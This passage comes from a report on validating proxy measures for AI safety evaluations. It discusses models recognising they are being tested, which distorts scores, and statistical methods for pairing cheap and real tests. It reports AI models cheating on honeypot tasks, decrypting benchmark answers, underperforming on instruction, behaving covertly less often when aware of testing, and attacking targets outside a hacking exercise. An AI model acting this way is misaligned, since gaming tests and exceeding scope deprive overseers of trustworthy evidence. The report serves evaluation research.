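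*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 37 open models, using only the chat conversations. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. But many were mostly recognising the format. On prompts where an exam-like format no longer indicated a test, the best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored above 0.64 fell to about 0.5.

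In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for unprompted signs of recognition instead. They gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of the answers contained no sign of recognition. They also used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. At its best layer, each model's probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones fairly well (AUROC above 0.7). Yet the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote never reached 0.19. This may be partly because the probe picked up differences in format between the test prompts and the real ones.

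Anthropic has found a similar mismatch in its models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the model showed clear internal signs of recognising a test in 6.8 percent of its turns in one set of audits. It both showed these signs and mentioned a test in only 0.3 percent of turns, so a developer who read only its output would have missed more than nine in ten of these cases.

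Newer models mention tests much more often in some safety evaluations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results. Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6 percent when it had the most time to reason, but was 9.6 percent in replayed coding tasks. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

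These rates depend on the test as well as the model. Forkast reports earlier Apollo figures of 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The 43 percent figure is well above the 27.7 percent in the Astra study. Comparing rates from different system cards can therefore suggest a trend that doesn't exist.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met Anthropic's threshold for evaluation awareness in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. A transcript meets the threshold only when the model shows internal signs of treating the situation as a test and a judge model connects those signs to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether this recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because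 nobody can correct a score for recognition without knowing the direction and size of its effect.

### Does recognition change what models do?

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. Training reduced the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the study also found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested and more often when they weren't, so it could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

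Suppose two models both misbehave in 2 percent of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 10 percent of tests and the new one recognises 50 percent, their measured rates will be 1.8 and 1.0 percent. The new model will look 44 percent safer, even though both misbehave equally often in real tasks. If the new model recognised 95 percent of tests, its measured rate would be only 0.1 percent.

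Something like this may have happened with Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a honeypot task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Across a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, but peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much in general. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

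But adding such a sentence can change behaviour for other reasons. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0 percent of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 percent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, but it also fell, to 12.2 percent, when the prompt described the situation as real. The models may have been more cautious whenever anything in the prompt suggested that their answer mattered.

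Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in tests and in comparable real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was correct. The models that most often misunderstood a test's purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

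The total rate at which models recognise tests can therefore hide differences in how recognition affects their behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models were more likely to comply with a request when they took it for a test of their capabilities. A model that suspects a test of its ethics may instead be less likely to comply, so counting both as "aware" would combine errors in opposite directions.

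A test that a model recognises can still show what the model is able to do. A model that fixes a difficult bug can fix that bug, even if it knew it was being tested. But success is good evidence of an ability only if the model succeeds in the intended way. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the answers, which is little evidence of how well it searches. A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do, because the model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could do so when instructed to.

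Harmful actions in a recognised test are harder to interpret. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before taking harmful actions, so this explanation isn't very reassuring.

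### Why validation expires

Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are consecutive versions of the same model. If peralice's results hold up, a developer who had shown that Fable 5.1 behaved almost the same with or without a mention of testing would have been badly wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2. Recognition can also change within one model's training. Heidari and colleagues found signs of it in 0.9 percent of answers from the base version of Olmo3-32B and 6.1 percent after its final stage of training.

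*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical final-stage alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had learned from beforehand. Developers therefore need to validate a proxy again whenever the model generation or training history changes.

Some results may survive an update. In Anthropic's experiments, for example, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The researchers knew this only because they retested the models afterwards.

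## What validation should a proxy pass before a decision rests on it?

Before relying on a proxy, a team should check how well the proxy has predicted the target in cases where the team measured both. The steps below combine methods from medicine and AI evaluation. No official body requires all of them.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision, and whether it depends on a rate, an order or a direction | A proxy can be right about one and wrong about the others |
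| 2. Define the intervention class | Evidence about prompt edits may not apply to a new model |
| 3. Measure proxy and target on the same cases, for several systems or changes | Only paired results show how the two are related |
| 4. Correct for noise | Small samples can make a good proxy look weak |
| 5. Compare the proxy's predictions with simple ones, such as "no change" | A proxy that can't beat them adds nothing |
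| 6. Set a threshold from the cost of each error | A missed danger may cost far more than an unnecessary test |
| 7. Try the rule on systems that played no part in setting it | A rule can fit old results by chance |
| 8. After adoption, keep measuring the target in a random sample | Otherwise the team won't notice if the proxy stops working |
| 9. Set an expiry date | Models, users and tests all change |

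Measuring both the proxy and the real outcome usually takes the most resources of any step in validation, but a team can do it gradually. In *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask medical researchers to consider recording the true outcome even in trials too small to give a clear answer about it. Those records help later researchers validate the surrogate and may reveal harms. An AI team could similarly run a few real cases alongside every proxy test. These cases won't settle any single decision, but after a year or two the team will have a log of paired results that can help validate the proxy.

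### A worked case: captions instead of photographs

Suppose the household robot team wants to know whether it can adopt new safety prompts without testing them on photographs. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The photographs come from volunteers' homes, and the team has to delete them after each test, so a test on 2,000 new photographs costs $20,000. The team can keep written captions of the scenes, and a test on 2,000 captions costs $200.

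The team needs to predict a direction, that is, whether a new prompt will make the robot miss fewer dangers. The intervention class is edits to the current model's safety prompt. For each of its last ten edits, the team ran the old and new prompts on both the photographs and their captions. The table shows by how many percentage points each edit reduced the share of dangers the robot missed.

| Edit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
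|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction with captions | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reduction with photographs | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The best straight line through these points is

reduction with photographs = −0.56 + 0.64 × reduction with captions,

and its *R²* is 0.76. Some of the scatter around the line is noise. If an edit changes about 10 percent of the robot's answers, a test on 2,000 scenes has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Correcting for this raises the *R²* to about 0.89, provided that the random errors in the two tests are unrelated.

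The threshold depends on what each mistake costs. An unnecessary photo test wastes $20,000. Suppose a harmful prompt, one that makes the robot miss more dangers, costs $400,000 in recalls and repairs if adopted. A photo test is then worth its price whenever the chance of harm is above 20,000/400,000, or 5 percent. Given the scatter around the line, the chance of harm falls to 5 percent when a prompt improves the caption score by 4.4 points. Correcting for noise in the photo results would lower this threshold to roughly 3.8 points, but the team keeps 4.4 because ten edits are too few for a reliable correction.

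The team then tries the line on five later edits that it had set aside.

| Reduction with captions | Predicted reduction with photographs | Actual reduction with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 3 |

The predictions are wrong by 0.9 points on average. Assuming that each edit would do as well as the average earlier one (2.3 points) gives an average error of 1.3, and assuming no change gives 2.6, so the captions add some predictive information. All three edits above the threshold helped.

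The team also tests the line on two upgrades to the underlying model. The upgrades improved the caption score by 10 and 12 points, so the line predicted reductions of 5.8 and 7.1 points with photographs. The actual results were a reduction of 1 point and an increase of 2. The captions may be useless for judging upgrades, so the team uses them only for prompt edits.

An engineer proposes a prompt that improves the caption score by 6 points. The expected reduction with photographs is 3.3 points, with about a 1.5 percent chance that the prompt does harm, so the team adopts it without a photo test. Another prompt improves the caption score by only 3 points and has about a 15 percent chance of doing harm, so the team tests it with photographs first.

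Ten edits are still weak evidence, because the 95 percent interval for the uncorrected *R²* runs from about 0.28 to 0.94. So the team still runs the photo test on a random half of the prompts it adopts. If the results are clearly worse than predicted, it returns to testing every prompt. The rule expires after six months, because by then engineers may have learned to write prompts that suit the captions. It expires sooner if the model changes.

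### Combining many cheap results with a few real ones

The team can't use this rule to say how often the robot misses a danger in a photograph. It could estimate that rate with *prediction-powered inference*, which takes the average of many cheap results and corrects it with a few paired ones. If *f* is the cheap result for a case and *Y* is the real one, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *f*<sub>j</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*Y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>).

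The first average covers *N* cases with only a proxy result. The second covers *n* cases with both a proxy result and the result it stands in for, and measures how far off the proxy is. These *n* cases must be a random sample from the same source as the *N* cases, or the correction will be wrong for the *N* cases.

For example, suppose the robot misses the danger in 22 percent of 5,000 captions. In another 200 scenes, it misses 20 percent with the caption and 31 percent with the photograph. Adding this 11-point correction to the 22 percent gives an estimated rate of 33 percent for photographs. If the robot misses the danger both ways in 34 of the 200 scenes, the margin of error is 5.6 points, compared with 6.4 from the 200 photographs alone. Matching that precision without captions would take about 260 photographs, so the captions reduce the number needed by 60, or 23 percent.

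That is a modest saving for 5,000 extra tests. More captions would hardly help, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on the 200 pairs. Caption and photograph results have a correlation of 0.58 here. If they were unrelated, the margin of error would grow to 8.6 points, and the team would do better to ignore the captions. Evaluators can avoid this by giving proxy results less weight when they predict poorly. Even with the best weighting and unlimited proxy results, the share of real tests saved can't exceed the square of the correlation, about a third here.

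Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method with a real robot arm in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. They photographed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made 3D models of them so they could test the arm on each object both in reality and in simulation. Each estimate used 60 paired cases and hundreds or thousands of further simulations.

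| What they tested | Correlation between paired results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| A policy trained only to pick up a tomato, on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| A general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| The same general-purpose policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The second and third tests differ only in one starting position, which was hard for the robot both in simulation and in reality. With that position included, the simulator seemed useful, but probably only because its results separated the hard position from the easy ones. Among the three easy positions, it could not predict when the robot would fail.

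Badithela and colleagues also tried to make the pairs match by using the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real run. Their savings are below the theoretical limit, partly because their method gives the simulator full weight and uses cautious intervals that are valid even for small samples.

Evaluators often have many tasks and only a handful of human labels for each. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation* proposes learning from the other tasks how the proxy relates to the truth, then correcting each task with its own labels. In a study of models' answers about the 2024 US presidential election, this method gave much narrower intervals when labels were scarce. However, using the other tasks can beat a well-weighted version of the ordinary method only if the relationship between proxy and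 truth is curved.

### A perfect score on the wrong label

Many safety tests have no paired results. For instance, developers score a detector for harmful replies against labels from a keyword list, without checking whether the replies were harmful. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, proves that even a perfect score against such labels guarantees nothing about the behaviour that matters.

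The proof measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful reply scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose the detector's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the keyword list marks as harmful exactly the replies that score above 0.5. Against those labels, the detector has a perfect AUROC of 1. Now suppose the keyword label is correct for 75 percent of replies, whatever their score. A harmful reply then scores above 0.5 with probability 0.75, and a harmless one with probability 0.25. The detector ranks a pair correctly if the harmful reply is in the upper half and the harmless one is in the lower half, which happens 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 percent of the time. Both are in the same half 37.5 percent of the time, and the detector ranks half of those pairs correctly, which adds 18.75 percent. Its AUROC against the true labels is therefore 0.75.

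In this construction, the detector always scores perfectly against the keyword list, but its true AUROC equals the share of correct labels. If half the labels are correct, its true AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, and if all of them are wrong, it is 0.

Psychologists call the underlying problem *criterion contamination*. The label depends on the same surface feature as the detector, such as alarming words, so the two agree with each other more than either agrees with the truth. Real labels are rarely as bad as the worst cases in the proof, and Xiao gives a condition under which a good score carries over. If the detector's scores for truly harmful replies are distributed almost as they are for replies labelled harmful, and likewise for harmless replies, then its AUROC against the labels must be close to its AUROC against the truth. Checking that condition requires true labels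 for a sample of the same replies, so the developer still needs paired measurements.

### How strong does the relationship have to be?

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the few numerical standards for proxies in AI. It calls for researchers to measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. They would divide the performance of people who have the model by the performance of people who don't. Researchers have to use safe tasks for this because they can't ethically ask volunteers to build a biological weapon.

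One proposal is to describe every task by a list of traits. The example given uses 18, including the expertise a task requires, how much biology it involves, and how easily someone could detect it. A formula turns two such lists into a *similarity index*. Before applying a proxy to a dangerous task, researchers would have to show that it predicts results on safe tasks of known similarity, with an *R²* above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the relationship.

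This is a good way to make researchers explain why they think one task resembles another, but Vaccaro and colleagues present it as a starting point that still needs testing, and the details have problems. The appendix requires a correlation of only 0.25, an *R²* of about 0.06. In a worked example with parameters chosen for illustration, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 percent chance of being valid, but one with a similarity of zero would still have a 68 percent chance. Doubling all the weights in the similarity formula also halves the result.

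The example list also omits manual skill. An index without that trait might rate biology problems at a computer as close to laboratory work, although models helped novices far more with the computer problems than with the laboratory work.

The *R²* threshold is also low by medical standards. The table shows how much meeting each standard would reduce the typical error, compared with always predicting the average.

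| Standard | *R²* | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, appendix | 0.06 | 3% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, main text | 0.25 | 13% |
| Upper limit of a "poor" correlation in the survey of cancer drug approvals | 0.49 | 29% |
| IQWiG, Germany's health technology agency | 0.72, at the lower end of the 95 percent interval | At least 47% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Vaccaro and colleagues, because medical researchers usually calculate *R²* on the same trials they used to fit the line, which inflates it. A weak proxy can also help decide which models need a closer look, but a 13 percent reduction is far too small to justify declaring a model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, which is a reason to demand more of a proxy used for reassurance.

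A team that can set a threshold from its costs, as in the caption example, needs enough paired results to know how uncertain its predictions are, but it doesn't need a universal standard for *R²*.

### Three levels of reliance

The FDA allows a drug company to do more with a surrogate endpoint as the evidence for it improves. AI developers could adopt a similar scheme for proxies. No regulator uses the one proposed below.

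| Level | Evidence | What the proxy can support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A plausible reason to expect a link, but few or no paired results | Finding problems and choosing what to test next |
| Provisional | Paired results from the same intervention class that beat simple baselines, but too few for a precise estimate | Changes that are easy to reverse, with target tests of a large random share of them |
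| Validated | A precise estimate, correct predictions for held-out systems, and successful audits | Decisions without a target test, within the intervention class and until the expiry date |

The robot team's caption test would be provisional for prompt edits and only a candidate for model upgrades. OpenAI's deployment simulation would be provisional at best for predicting changes between models, because its registered forecasts were not clearly more accurate than assuming no change.

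A provisional proxy should have a deadline for completing the target tests, because an AI developer would have the same incentive to delay them as a drug company has with a confirmatory trial. If the developer misses the deadline or the proxy fails an audit, the proxy should return to the candidate level.

### When nobody can observe the target

Some targets are too dangerous or too rare to measure. For example, a developer can't let several models cause a catastrophe to find out which test would have predicted it. Without paired results, a proxy for such an event stays at the candidate level, however sensible it seems.

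Such a proxy is still more useful as a warning than as reassurance. Suppose that 10 percent of models of some kind could cause a disaster, and that a test wrongly flags 20 percent of the safe ones. Experts can only guess that it catches between 30 and 90 percent of the dangerous ones.

| | If the test catches 30% | If the test catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 14% | 33% |
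| Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous | 9% | 1.4% |

A flag is a reason for more caution. But if the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, passing it reduces the risk only from 10 to 9 percent. Nobody can find out the true catch rate without observing the disaster.

A team can sometimes test the parts of an event when it can't test the whole. For example, an agent can copy itself to an outside computer only if it can read its own files, reach the internet and get access to a machine there. A team can test each of these abilities safely in a sandbox. If the agent lacks any one of them, it can't copy itself out, so the team doesn't need a statistical relationship between the test results and the event. This argument depends on the team having identified every route the agent could take and on the agent trying its best in the tests. It stops holding once a newer model gains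 the missing ability.

A second approach is to check whether the proxy predicts milder, more common failures of the same kind, such as deleting a temporary file without permission. This provides some paired data, but the team has to assume that the relationship also holds for severe failures. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and justify such assumptions, including the validity of their proxy tasks, but think that developers can't yet justify many of them well.

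The team can also rely less on the proxy by limiting the damage the agent can do. If the team backs up a customer database, an agent that wipes it causes a few hours of disruption instead of permanent data loss, so the team can accept weaker evidence before giving the agent access. Where no safeguard can limit the damage, the decision shouldn't rest on a good score from an unvalidated proxy.

### What official bodies ask for

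The most detailed official requirements are in the European Union, where the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a safety chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). The signatories listed there include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

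The Code requires evaluations to have *external validity*, meaning their results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A company may show this, for example, by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and how varied it is. The tests must also match how people are likely to use the model, including the tools it will have, and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.

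Several other rules correspond to steps in the procedure above. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, uncertainty in the assessments, which may come from the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". It must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must monitor the model after release, and update its report if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its tests. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

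These rules cover monitoring and expiry fairly well, but they don't explicitly require paired measurement. A company could apparently satisfy the definition of external validity by describing how its test differs from real use, without measuring how much the difference matters. The closest the Code gets to requiring a check on whether earlier tests predicted correctly is its reference to historical accuracy, which it includes only as an example.

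More demanding rules would take more resources to follow. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes work by its staff on how evaluations can give useful information about risk without overburdening developers.

British and American bodies mostly give advice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that an international network of government institutes wants evaluators to design tests with real conditions in mind, use realistic software around the model, and report uncertainty. UK AISI says the gold standard for judging a scientific assistant is a study that measures how much the model helps people, but such studies are too slow to repeat for every new model. To test for unsafe abilities, UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* suggests imitating the dangerous parts of a task. It also tells evaluators to read the logs by hand, in case a broken tool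 has made a model look less capable than it is.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduced a draft guide for voluntary use and asked for comments by 31 March 2026. It acknowledges that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has also published a guide to statistical models for benchmarks, announced in its *New Report*. These models estimate how well an AI system would do on a wider set of similar questions, and how uncertain that estimate is. NIST tested them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. They help correct for noise, but they can't show whether a benchmark's questions resemble real use.

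In July 2026 the international network published a guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026). The guide does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers evaluators who test agents to other documents for much of the detail.
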